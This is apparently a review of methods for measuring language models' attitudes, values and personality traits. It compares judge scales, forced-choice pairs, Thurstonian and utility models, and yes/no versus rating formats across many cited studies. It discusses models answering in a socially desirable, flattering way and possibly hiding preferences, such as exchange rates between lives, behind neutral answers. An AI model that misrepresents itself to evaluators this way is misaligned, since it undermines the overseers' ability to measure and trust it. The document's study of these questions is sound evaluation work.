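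For researchers who do want graded scores, the evidence favours short scales. Li and colleagues found that scores from models and people agreed best on a 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). In a small check for *PersistBench* (2026), three judges agreed more often when using a five-point rubric than when using longer ones, but all three gave the same score only 40% of the time. Neither comparison included a pass/fail format.

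### When only the judge's scale changes

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee had five models score the same texts on 16 scales. Each scale allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and was either centred on 0 or had no negative numbers. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning level. The models scored the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

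Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature. They also divided the range into equal thirds, such as left, centre and right, and counted how many texts moved to a different third from one scale to the other.

| Feature changed | Average change in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
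| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of this. When Jo and colleagues switched between whole numbers and any number, scores on three-point scales moved by 0.146. If scores are spread evenly, forcing them onto three points moves them by 0.125 on average, which would account for most of that change. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013, but they moved by 0.078. Ordinary variation between runs probably also contributed, since the three open-weight models ran at temperature 1.

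Neither explanation accounts for the toxicity results. When the models could use any number, they placed 47% to 52% of comments in the top third on scales with negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% on scales without them. They apparently treated 0 as "not toxic", although on a scale from −5 to +5, −5 had that meaning. Depending on the feature changed, 29% to 40% of comments switched category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews. Negative numbers may have affected the toxicity scores so much because toxicity runs from none to a high degree, while the other two qualities run between opposites.

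A detailed rubric barely changed how sensitive the scores were to the scale, with a difference of at most 0.007. The rubric listed the aspects of each construct and described low and high scores, and the model scored every aspect before giving a final score. For political leaning, the rubric lowered agreement with the human labels from 0.56 to 0.51, though those labels described the news outlet, not the sentence. More reasoning reduced the average change in score by only 0.006 to 0.016.

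The effect may be smaller when a judge has less room for interpretation. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on several scales. On five benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, science and coding, switching from a five-point scale to 0–10 or 0–100 changed 5% to 10% of scores by more than 10 points after conversion to a 100-point scale. On a sixth benchmark, which tests whether a model follows instructions, 20% to 24% of scores changed by that much.

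These results make it doubtful that attitudes scored from text can be compared across studies. If one model's replies about shutdown average 0.60 in one study and another model's average 0.70 in a second, the judges' scales alone could explain the gap. The risk is lower within one study, because every model is scored on the same scale and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. The safest check is to score the replies again on a second scale and see whether the models keep their order. The numbering should also suit the attitude. Negative numbers can represent opposition on a scale of support for shutdown, but a scale of resistance to shutdown should start at 0, for no resistance.

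### One persona, three instruments

A different way to test free-text scores is to measure the same thing by other means. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, did so for personality traits. Four models each played 75 well-known people and fictional characters and 200 users reconstructed from chat logs. Every persona went through three instruments, which scored six traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, from 1 to 5:

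- 18 agree/disagree statements, asked five times in shuffled order
- 30 everyday situations with fixed courses of action, each of which already had a score
- 18 open questions about past behaviour, which a judge model scored three times against a rubric

Only the open questions needed a judge. Its instructions were to quote evidence from the answer, ignore length and vivid writing, and look for reasons against a high score.

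Zhang and colleagues used two statistics to compare the other two instruments with the agree/disagree statements. The ordinary correlation r is high when personas that score high on one instrument also score high on the other. *Lin's concordance* is high only if the scores themselves also match. If the judge scored every persona exactly one point below its agree/disagree score, and scores on both instruments had a standard deviation of 1, r would be 1 but concordance only 0.67.

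| Agreement with the statements (r / concordance) | Well-known personas | WildChat users | LMSYS users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
| Free text with a judge | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.42 |

Scores from free text agreed less with scores from the statements in every group, and the difference was larger for concordance. A judge's scores can therefore rank personas in roughly the right order but still be poor estimates of the ratings those personas would give themselves. Part of the agreement in both rows may also reflect the same way of answering across instruments, since the same model completed all three.

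The study plausibly attributes the lower correlations to noise from the judge, but free text also had only three questions per trait, while the fixed choices had five. Replacing the judge with either of two others changed the correlations by only about 0.02 on average, which suggests that the choice of judge had little effect on the ordering. The judges could still differ in severity, because a uniformly harsher judge would produce the same correlations.

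For the well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores with personality ratings by an online community. Free text again had the lower correlation, 0.52 against 0.57 for the fixed choices. But its average error relative to the community's ratings was smaller for all four models, at 0.78 to 0.88 points compared with 0.87 to 0.98. This comparison is rough because the community had voted on the five broad traits but not the six narrower ones. Still, there is no sign in it that the judge made the free-text scores less accurate overall than the fixed-choice scores.

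## Does choosing between two statements give a better measure than rating each one?

A model that rates statements one at a time can agree with every flattering one. This is *socially desirable responding*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression instead of accurate ones, and it inflates ratings in models as it does in people. Paired forced choice can avoid this by making the model choose between two equally flattering statements, so that its choice has to depend on something other than how flattering they are.

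### Matching the statements

A pair such as "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties" would be useless, because any respondent trying to impress would pick the first. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 better-matched pairs from a public list of statements about the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). Four of them show the idea:

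| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Am easy to satisfy (agreeableness) | 6.63 | Talk to a lot of different people at parties (extraversion) | 6.65 |
| Get back at others (low agreeableness) | 1.03 | Shirk my duties (low conscientiousness) | 1.03 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.62 |

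GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), and a statement's score is the average of its 60 ratings. An optimisation program then searched for 30 pairs that used each trait 12 times and kept the largest gap in desirability between paired statements as small as possible. The last pair in the table is the worst match of the 30, and the average gap is only 0.03.

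On a separate list of 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, so the scores probably reflect human norms well. But the models rated how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person". "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both score 9.00 on that standard, though the second might be more flattering to a model answering as an AI assistant.

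### What fixed totals hide

The simplest way to score paired choices is to give a point to the chosen statement. Suppose researchers want to know how much two models accept shutdown, monitoring and outside audits, and they show each model every pair of statements once.

| | Shutdown | Monitoring | Audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's stance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Model B's stance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
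| Points for either model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Model A favours all three statements and model B opposes all three, but they get the same scores. Each choice between two statements gives one point, so three pairs always produce three points, and the total can't show how much a model accepts the statements overall. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*.

Changes over time are misleading too. If further training raises model A's stance on audits from 0.7 to 0.95, audits go from 0 points to 2. Shutdown then drops from 2 points to 1 and monitoring from 1 to 0, although the model's stances on them haven't changed.

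Fixed totals also distort the correlations between traits. If k scores have equal variance and always sum to the same total, their average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five traits. In the human data Okada and colleagues used, the Big Five correlate at about +0.31 on average once neuroticism is reverse-scored, so people who are high on one desirable trait tend to be high on the others.

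### How a Thurstonian model recovers more

A *Thurstonian model*, named after Louis Thurstone, gives each statement a utility, meaning how well it fits the respondent, and assumes that the respondent picks the statement with the higher one. In the version for questionnaires, the utility is a × θ. Here θ is the respondent's level on a trait (not a stance on a single item), with 0 as the average, and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For a statement worded in the opposite direction, a is negative. Leaving out a constant for each pair, the probability of choosing the second statement is

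p = σ((a₂θ₂ − a₁θ₁) / √2)

One respondent might have trait levels of 1.0 and 1.5, and another −0.5 and 0. If a is 1 for both statements, the choice depends only on the difference between the traits. That difference is 0.5 for both respondents, so each picks the second statement 59% of the time. If the first statement is reversed, so that a₁ = −1, the choice depends on the sum of the traits, and the respondents pick the second statement 85% and 41% of the time. Using both kinds of pair therefore makes it possible to estimate both the differences between traits and their overall level.

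Reversed statements are usually unflattering, which makes them hard to match with positive statements about other traits. Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of their pairs to mix directions, and 12 of the 30 published pairs do, exactly the minimum. All 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait where a high level is undesirable. If we score that trait as emotional stability instead, both statements in every pair point the same way. We can then infer a respondent's overall level only from pairs where one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other.

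The method also assumes that a statement has the same value of *a* whichever statement it is paired with. *From Likert to Forced Choice* (Fu, Kyllonen and Tan, 2024) describes this as a common assumption and reports a study designed to check it. Estimating the values of *a* also takes many respondents. Okada and colleagues had nine language models play 50 personas under two instructions, which produced up to 900 completed questionnaires per format, and they assumed that each statement worked the same way in all nine. An evaluator with one language model and its default persona couldn't fit such a statistical model from scratch.

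### Ranking three statements

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats on six models. Each model rated 120 personality statements on a seven-point scale, then ranked them in blocks of three from most to least like itself. The statements in each block came from different traits. Their desirability differed by up to two points on a ten-point scale, so they were matched much less closely than the 30 pairs.

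The top statement scored 1, the middle one 0 and the last −1, with the signs reversed for statements worded in the opposite direction. The total is therefore always zero in any block whose statements are all worded in the same direction.

In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Ranking put conscientiousness further ahead of agreeableness and pushed extraversion lower. Li and colleagues concluded that forced choice captures differences between models better. Their results are less clear, because GPT-3.5-Turbo differed from the other models in the ratings but resembled them in the rankings. The format also partly creates the wider gaps between *traits*, since a model has to rank three statements even if it would rate all of them 6. When a model ranked all three equally, the researchers asked again until it gave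 a proper order.

They also report that forced choice was more consistent in five of the six models:

| | Forced-choice index | Likert index | Gap implied by the Likert index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 2.1 |

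The two indices measure different things, however. The forced-choice index is the share of presentations in which a model ranks two statements the same way, over all six orders of a block. It can't fall below 0.50, and random rankings would score about 0.66 on average. The Likert index compares a model's average rating of positively worded statements with its average converted rating of reversed ones. A model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect 1.

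Llama's gap of 4.7 points is what we would see if it rated nearly every statement between 6 and 7, or nearly every statement between 1 and 2, regardless of the statement's direction. Forced choice removes that problem because it has no "agree" answer to overuse. The table is therefore a good reason to distrust the ratings, but it doesn't show that the rankings are more reliable. The claim that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature has even less support, since Li and colleagues varied the temperature only in the forced-choice test.

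### Asking models to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues tested desirability directly. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families each played 50 synthetic personas, whose descriptions were based on known target levels on the five traits. As each persona, the model rated the 60 statements one by one and judged the 30 pairs. The pairs used a *graded forced choice* scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate). Despite its name, the scale allows a neutral answer of 4 ("About the same").

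The personas answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give "a really good impression". The measure of distortion was

d = average shift in a trait score / standard deviation of the shifts

with positive values for shifts in the desirable direction. If scores rose by 0.6 on average and the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 1.2.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
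|---|---|---|
| Typical d, averaged over traits | above 0.5 | below 0.5, and below 0.2 for some models |
| Correlation with the target levels, honest instructions | often higher than for pairs | 0.50 or more in most models |

With ratings, all five traits shifted in the desirable direction in every model, about as much as in people told to fake their answers. Choosing between matched statements reduced the average distortion in all nine models, but it usually also recovered the personas' target levels less well, so an evaluator has to trade less distortion against better recovery. Okada and colleagues treat a distortion above d = 0.5 as a reason to avoid a format and a correlation of at least 0.50 with the target levels as acceptable.

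Part of the loss may come from having less data, since there were 60 ratings but only 30 pair judgments. Fewer answers make the scores noisier, which raises the standard deviation of the shifts and lowers d even if the average shift stays the same.

A more serious problem is that the drop in distortion and the loss of recovery may share a cause. The instruction to impress moves all five traits in the desirable direction together, and the 30 pairs are poor at detecting any change the traits share, whether or not the change is real. The correlations with the target levels don't rule this out. Given how the researchers generated the personas, a persona's average level across the five traits accounts for about 45% of the variation in a typical trait. A test that missed this average completely, but measured everything else perfectly, would still correlate with the targets at about 0.74.

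Matched pairs therefore seem well suited to finding out which of several flattering qualities fits a model best, but they provide weak evidence of whether the model has much or little of all of them.

### Inferring values from choices between outcomes

Researchers also use paired choices to infer what a model values. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the options are states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The study used 500 of them and 23 models. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones. The researchers presented these in both orders, usually with ten samples per prompt, and fitted

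P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. With averages of 1.0 and 0.5 and a σ of 0.5 for both, the model would choose the first outcome 76% of the time. The formula assumes that the two utilities vary independently. Adding 10 to every μ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the utilities are only relative and have no natural zero.

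The models' choices were highly consistent with one another. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25% for random choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fit.

Orderly choices show that a model follows some consistent rule, but the rule could be as shallow as picking the more pleasant description. Evidence is mixed on whether the utilities guide anything beyond these choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to over 60% of open-ended questions. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to improve models' work by using the models' preferences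 as incentives.

The best-known results are the *exchange rates*. For N lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln N + b and looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the rate is

N_US / N_Japan = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

so it depends on the slope as well as on the gap between countries. A gap of 1.15 gives a rate of about 3 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.5. A low slope means that the number of lives has little influence on the model's choices. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a small preference between countries combined with weak attention to the numbers.

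### When the model has no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that comparing two options can produce stronger preferences than rating each one. They gave five models 600 pairs of job application letters, with the two letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The models' ratings varied more when they compared the two letters on a five-point scale than when they rated each letter separately, which produced differences clustered near neutral. The average preference differed between the two methods for three of the six cultural dimensions, significant at the 1% level.

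Comparing two statements might reveal small preferences that separate ratings miss, but Khan and colleagues argue that it can also create preferences. They had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions. When a four-point scale forced it to lean one way, its answers produced a ranking of countries, much as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

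Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. They argue that models express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter. In pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often chose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter. Averaging over both orders then gives each outcome 50% of the choices, and so equal utilities. A ranking can only appear if a model's choices depend on the content of the outcomes.

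That reply works for a completely indifferent model, but not for one with a very slight leaning. Such a model might choose the same outcome in 20 out of 20 samples and still select "No preference" when that option is offered. The fitted utilities would then be far apart, because they measure how consistently a model chooses, not how much the difference matters.

However, GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because "no preference" is clearly the most socially acceptable answer to a question about whose lives count for more. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. The experiment can't show whether the model was being tactful or was really indifferent. It also covers only one model, now more than two years old, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates.

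Unequal numbers would make a sharper test. Suppose the model can choose to save ten people in the United States, save one person in Japan, or answer "No preference". If it values all lives equally, it should save the ten. Saving the one would support the exchange rate, and "No preference" would suggest that the model is avoiding the comparison.

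## Do the formats lead to the same conclusion about a model?

GPT-4o ranked lives by country when its answers had to lean one way, but rated them all equal when it could answer "No preference". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar problem with political opinions. It examined the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's fixed answers. When models were not forced to, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed depending on how the prompt forced a choice, how it phrased the statements, and whether the models could reply in their own words.

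Refusals probably explain part of this. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an earlier informal check, GPT-3.5 refused to give an opinion on 33 of 62 questions asked without answer options. It gave opinions much more often when it had to pick an option, so a forced choice can turn refusals into political positions.

Faulborn and colleagues (2025) later tried many different prompts on 11 models and classified the political stance of 88,110 responses. They found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that measured bias often varied from prompt to prompt. Even so, models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than models without that training.

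Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by citing 2024 work in which the direction of models' political bias stayed the same across questionnaires, and limits its own claims to positions on this test. That seems a fair defence, but questionnaires with fixed answers may share the same distortions, so their agreement doesn't show that the direction would hold in free text.

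### Support in ratings and in yes/no answers

Lu and colleagues found that models supported value statements less often in yes/no answers than in ratings, and also tested whether the answer labels caused the gap. They studied five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The statements ranged from "Abortion should be a legal option" to "Thanksgiving should be moved to a different date". For each statement, a model played about 30 survey respondents (as few as eight for some models), using profiles with details such as age, education and political views. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and randomly chose whether to count ratings of exactly 5 as support.

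| Format | Option the prompt explains last | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | support | 74.5% |
| Yes = support, no = oppose | oppose | 60.7% |
| 0 = oppose, 1 = support | support | 65.7% |
| 0 = support, 1 = oppose | oppose | 58.7% |

The gap remained when the answers were digits, so the words "yes" and "no" can't explain it. The two digit versions average 62.2%, still 12 points below the ratings.

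The order of the options may explain some of the gap, since support was lowest in the two versions that explained opposition last. The version where 1 means support is the closest match to the rating scale, because both prompts explain support last. Between these two, the gap shrinks to 9 points, with a standard deviation of 9 points, apparently across the five models. Five models are too few to establish a gap that varies so much.

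If the remaining gap is real, the models' cut-off for support lies above the middle of the rating scale. Lu and colleagues' regression fits that explanation. With digits as labels, it predicts that models support a statement rated exactly 5 only 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a model without the shift. A model that rates a statement 6 may support it too weakly to answer yes. Neither format gives the true level of support, because value statements have no correct answer to check it against.

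For that reason, Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that used human ratings as a reference. Eight people had rated the sentiment of 213 news headlines from 1 to 7. The models, again acting as simulated respondents, rated the same headlines from 1 to 6 and also sorted them into positive and negative. One version used the letters K and L as labels and swapped their meanings in half the trials, so that a preference for either letter would cancel out.

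| Format | Option the prompt explains last | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rating above the midpoint | positive | 39.9% |
| K or L | negative | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | negative | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | positive | 59.3% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards negative judgments in binary formats and also prefer the word "no". A preference for the last option would produce the same pattern. In all three binary versions, the judgment matching the last option was more common than in the ratings. Swapping K and L doesn't rule this out, since the prompt explained "positive" first in both cases. An evaluator who asked the yes/no question in both directions and averaged the results would have got 41.3%, close to the 39.9% from the ratings.

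The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 or more in every model and showed no significant overall bias. The binary answers leaned negative, though the 95% interval for this bias only just excludes zero. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the ratings, because the people also used a scale and were never asked to sort the headlines into positive and negative. Their answers might also have changed with the format, as those of the households in Honduras did.

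Because the models were simulating respondents, the 60.7% is their prediction of how a particular group of people would answer, and it doesn't show what the default assistant favours. Each profile stayed the same in every format, so differences between the profiles can't explain the gap. But the format may have changed how the models imitated survey respondents rather than how far they favoured the statements. In Huang's experiment, which assigned no profiles, the direction of the yes/no bias differed between models. It would be risky to use 14 points as a general correction for yes/no answers.

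### The same questions in three formats

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber added free text to the comparison in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class, and the model has to say who is bad at the subject. Half the questions come with a passage that gives enough information to answer, while the rest are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

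Each question appeared in three formats:

- multiple choice between the two people and an "unknown" option, in all six orders
- ratings of a statement about each person, such as "The boy is bad at math", on scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points
- free text, with or without a request for reasons, which a fourth model then assigned to one of the multiple-choice options

The models answered every version ten times. For the ambiguous questions, the bias score in the first and third formats is

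score = (1 − u) × (2q − 1)

where u is the share of "unknown" answers and q is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. The score is zero if the model always answers "unknown" or if its other answers fit the stereotype half the time. The table multiplies it by 100. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the formula.

| Ambiguous questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
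|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score, multiple choice | +16.4 | +15.7 | +10.8 |
| Bias score, ratings | +2.8 | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| Bias score, free text | +1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| "Unknown", multiple choice | 63.5% | 50.1% | 79.0% |
| "Unknown", free text | 97.5% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Stereotyped share of other answers, multiple choice | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| Stereotyped share of other answers, free text | 78% | 71% | 64% |

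Mistral had the highest bias score in multiple choice and the lowest in free text. Its lead over Llama in multiple choice was small, but its score dropped by 15 points in free text. The last two rows suggest that this drop came entirely from abstention. When Mistral did name a person in free text, its answer fitted the stereotype at least as often as in multiple choice, though that figure rests on only about 90 answers. The free-text score is therefore a reasonable measure of how often users would see a stereotyped answer, but it is misleading about which way the model leans when it does name a person.

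Merzlyakova and colleagues write that "unknown" answers were consistently more common in free text. Their results show this for Mistral and Llama, but Gemma's share of "unknown" answers fell from 79.0% to 66.3%. The category includes both refusals and replies that recognise the ambiguity, and judge errors may have added to it.

The rating scores are close to zero for a different reason. Equally strong ratings on opposite sides cancelled each other, which an average alone would not show. Gemma averaged −0.1, yet 24.4% of its ratings were strongly on the side of the stereotype. The share of such ratings was 22.3% for Llama and 34.7% for Mistral.

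These extremes could come from unbiased answers. The scoring rule counts strong disagreement with "The boy is bad at math" towards the stereotype about girls, and strong disagreement with the same statement about the girl against it. A model that strongly disagrees with both statements because the passage supports neither would average zero and still appear polarised. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such answers from real bias.

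On the questions with a settled answer, Gemma showed almost no bias in multiple choice (−0.3) but significant bias in ratings (+5.0). Mistral and Llama were significantly biased in both formats. None of the three showed significant bias in free text.

The order of the options also had a large effect. On ambiguous questions with words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral scored +7.4 in one order and +30.7 in another. That 23-point difference is larger than the drop from +16.6 to +0.1 between multiple choice and free text on the same questions. This contradicts the paper's statement that Mistral's shift between formats was larger than the effects of order, at least for this group of questions.

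In a second test, Merzlyakova and colleagues compared the models' answers to 158 OpinionQA questions about gender with those of the American public. Their main measure of the distance between the two sets of answers runs from 0 (the same distribution) to 1.

| Distance from the public's answers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
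| Free text | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Mistral was closest to the public in multiple choice and furthest from it in ratings, and Gemma was the reverse. Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers turned ratings into a distribution. They had each model rate a statement for every answer option, averaged the ratings and rescaled them to sum to 1. Average ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become shares of 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. In multiple choice, the same model might pick the first option every time, which gives 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The distribution from ratings looks more like a divided public, even though the model's preference is the same in both formats.

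Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out that a new format can change the task itself. "Who is bad at math?" asks for one person, while the rating version asks about each person separately, so a model can agree with both statements or reject both. In free text, the model isn't shown an "unknown" option and has to come up with it unprompted. The three formats may therefore each have measured a different decision, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong. All three models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to format.

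### Patterns that survive a change of format

Saim and Jiang (2026) found much closer agreement in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*. They had language models play 50 fictional characters, from Olaf in *Frozen* to Hannibal Lecter, in 500 everyday scenarios. Each scenario offered three reactions. In *surface acting*, the character shows an emotion they don't feel. In *deep acting*, they change the feeling before they respond, and in *genuine expression*, they show what they feel.

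The main test forced a choice between the three reactions. To check whether the format had shaped the results, Saim and Jiang also had GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 5 how likely the character was to react in each way. They then correlated the characters' personality traits with the characters' preferences in both formats. The table shows the forced-choice correlation first and the rating correlation second.

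| Trait | Surface acting | Deep acting | Genuine expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.45 / −0.28 | +0.60 / +0.63 | −0.57 / −0.52 |
| Emotional stability | −0.35 / −0.37 | +0.52 / +0.50 | −0.52 / −0.50 |
| Agreeableness | −0.28 / +0.12 | +0.14 / +0.24 | −0.07 / +0.19 |
| Extraversion | +0.11 / −0.02 | −0.20 / −0.29 | +0.18 / +0.12 |
| Openness | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.01 / −0.01 | −0.03 / +0.07 |

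Four of the 15 correlations changed sign between the forced choice and the ratings, but all four were weak and none was significant in either format. The ratings are especially useful for checking the negative correlation between genuine expression and conscientiousness, because the fixed total of a forced choice could have produced it by itself. Conscientious characters also rated genuine expression lower, so the format didn't create that correlation.

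A simple model shows why correlations can survive when levels don't. Suppose the answer in format f is

answer = a_f + b_f × θ + random error

where a_f shifts every answer by the same amount and b_f stretches or compresses the differences. As long as b_f is positive, neither changes the correlation between the answers and a trait, apart from the effect of random error. For example, a model might rate four statements at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. If another format lowers every answer by 0.2, the ratings become 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The order is the same and the two sets correlate perfectly, but the number of statements above the midpoint falls from three to one.

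This works only if the format affects everything being compared equally. Saim and Jiang's check used one model for all 50 characters, so the shift may well have been similar for each character. Merzlyakova and colleagues compared different models, and switching from multiple choice to free text lowered the bias score by 15.0 points for Mistral, 7.8 for Llama and 1.6 for Gemma. Unequal shifts like these can reverse a ranking. Huang's ratings, reversed yes/no questions and free-text choices agreed closely, but this agreement was also measured within each model, across dilemmas.

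Saim and Jiang's check, however, covered only GPT-5.4 and one of their two ways of describing a character. The prompts gave each character's scores on 40 pairs of adjectives, such as "disorganized – self-disciplined", and the researchers had chosen characters for their very different scores. Such strong differences may persist across formats more easily than subtle ones. The check also doesn't compare levels, so it can't show whether deep acting would be the favourite reaction in both formats.

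### Ratings and everyday replies

Results from two formats can agree without predicting how a model behaves. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, by Song, Choi and colleagues, compared models' questionnaire ratings with their probable replies to ordinary users. Eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families completed four questionnaires, two about ten basic values (such as benevolence and power) and two about the Big Five personality traits.

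For the replies, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries to chatbots and advice columns, each with five prepared answers. In an earlier study, 681 people had said how close each answer was to their own thinking, which linked the answers to particular values and traits. The researchers computed the probability of each answer under a model. They scored each value by averaging the log probabilities of the answers that expressed it, then compared the resulting ranking of values with the one from the questionnaires.

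| Average rank correlation over eight models | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and longer questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and shorter questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. For traits, the correlation between the replies and a questionnaire ranged from −0.80 to +0.90. With only five traits, random rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation for any single model is weak evidence. The gap between the first row and the other two is statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the length of the replies.

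In people, the prepared answers are related to what the questionnaires measure. Participants' questionnaire scores predicted which answers they found close to their own thinking, even for participants whose data the researchers had not used to link answers to values.

The questionnaire wording may explain some of the gap. "Has a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness, so a model can recognise the trait and give the flattering answer each time. When Song and colleagues asked the models which trait or value an item measured, their average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires but only 0.09 on the queries and replies.

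The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to be less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the longer personality questionnaire, the traits explained 49% of the variation in ratings before the rewording and 24% after it. On the values questionnaire, the share fell less clearly, from 53% to 43%. The ratings agreed more closely with the replies on both questionnaires. The models' ratings of the original items were therefore consistent partly because it was obvious what the items were about.

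Changes in the ratings also did not carry over to the replies. When the researchers compared four models before and after instruction training, scores for socially desirable values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires but in only seven of 12 in the replies. Prompts that assigned an age group, gender, education level or political side shifted the questionnaire scores much as those groups differ in a European survey. The average cosine similarity between the shifts and the survey differences was 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 in the replies, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

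The study's one serious limit is that the models didn't write the replies. The researchers used five prepared answers to avoid the errors of scoring free text, but a model might never produce any of them. To check this, they sampled ten replies per query from each model and ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable prepared answer typically came fourth. This is somewhat reassuring, but a text's probability falls with its length, so a short prepared answer could rank highly without being typical of the model.

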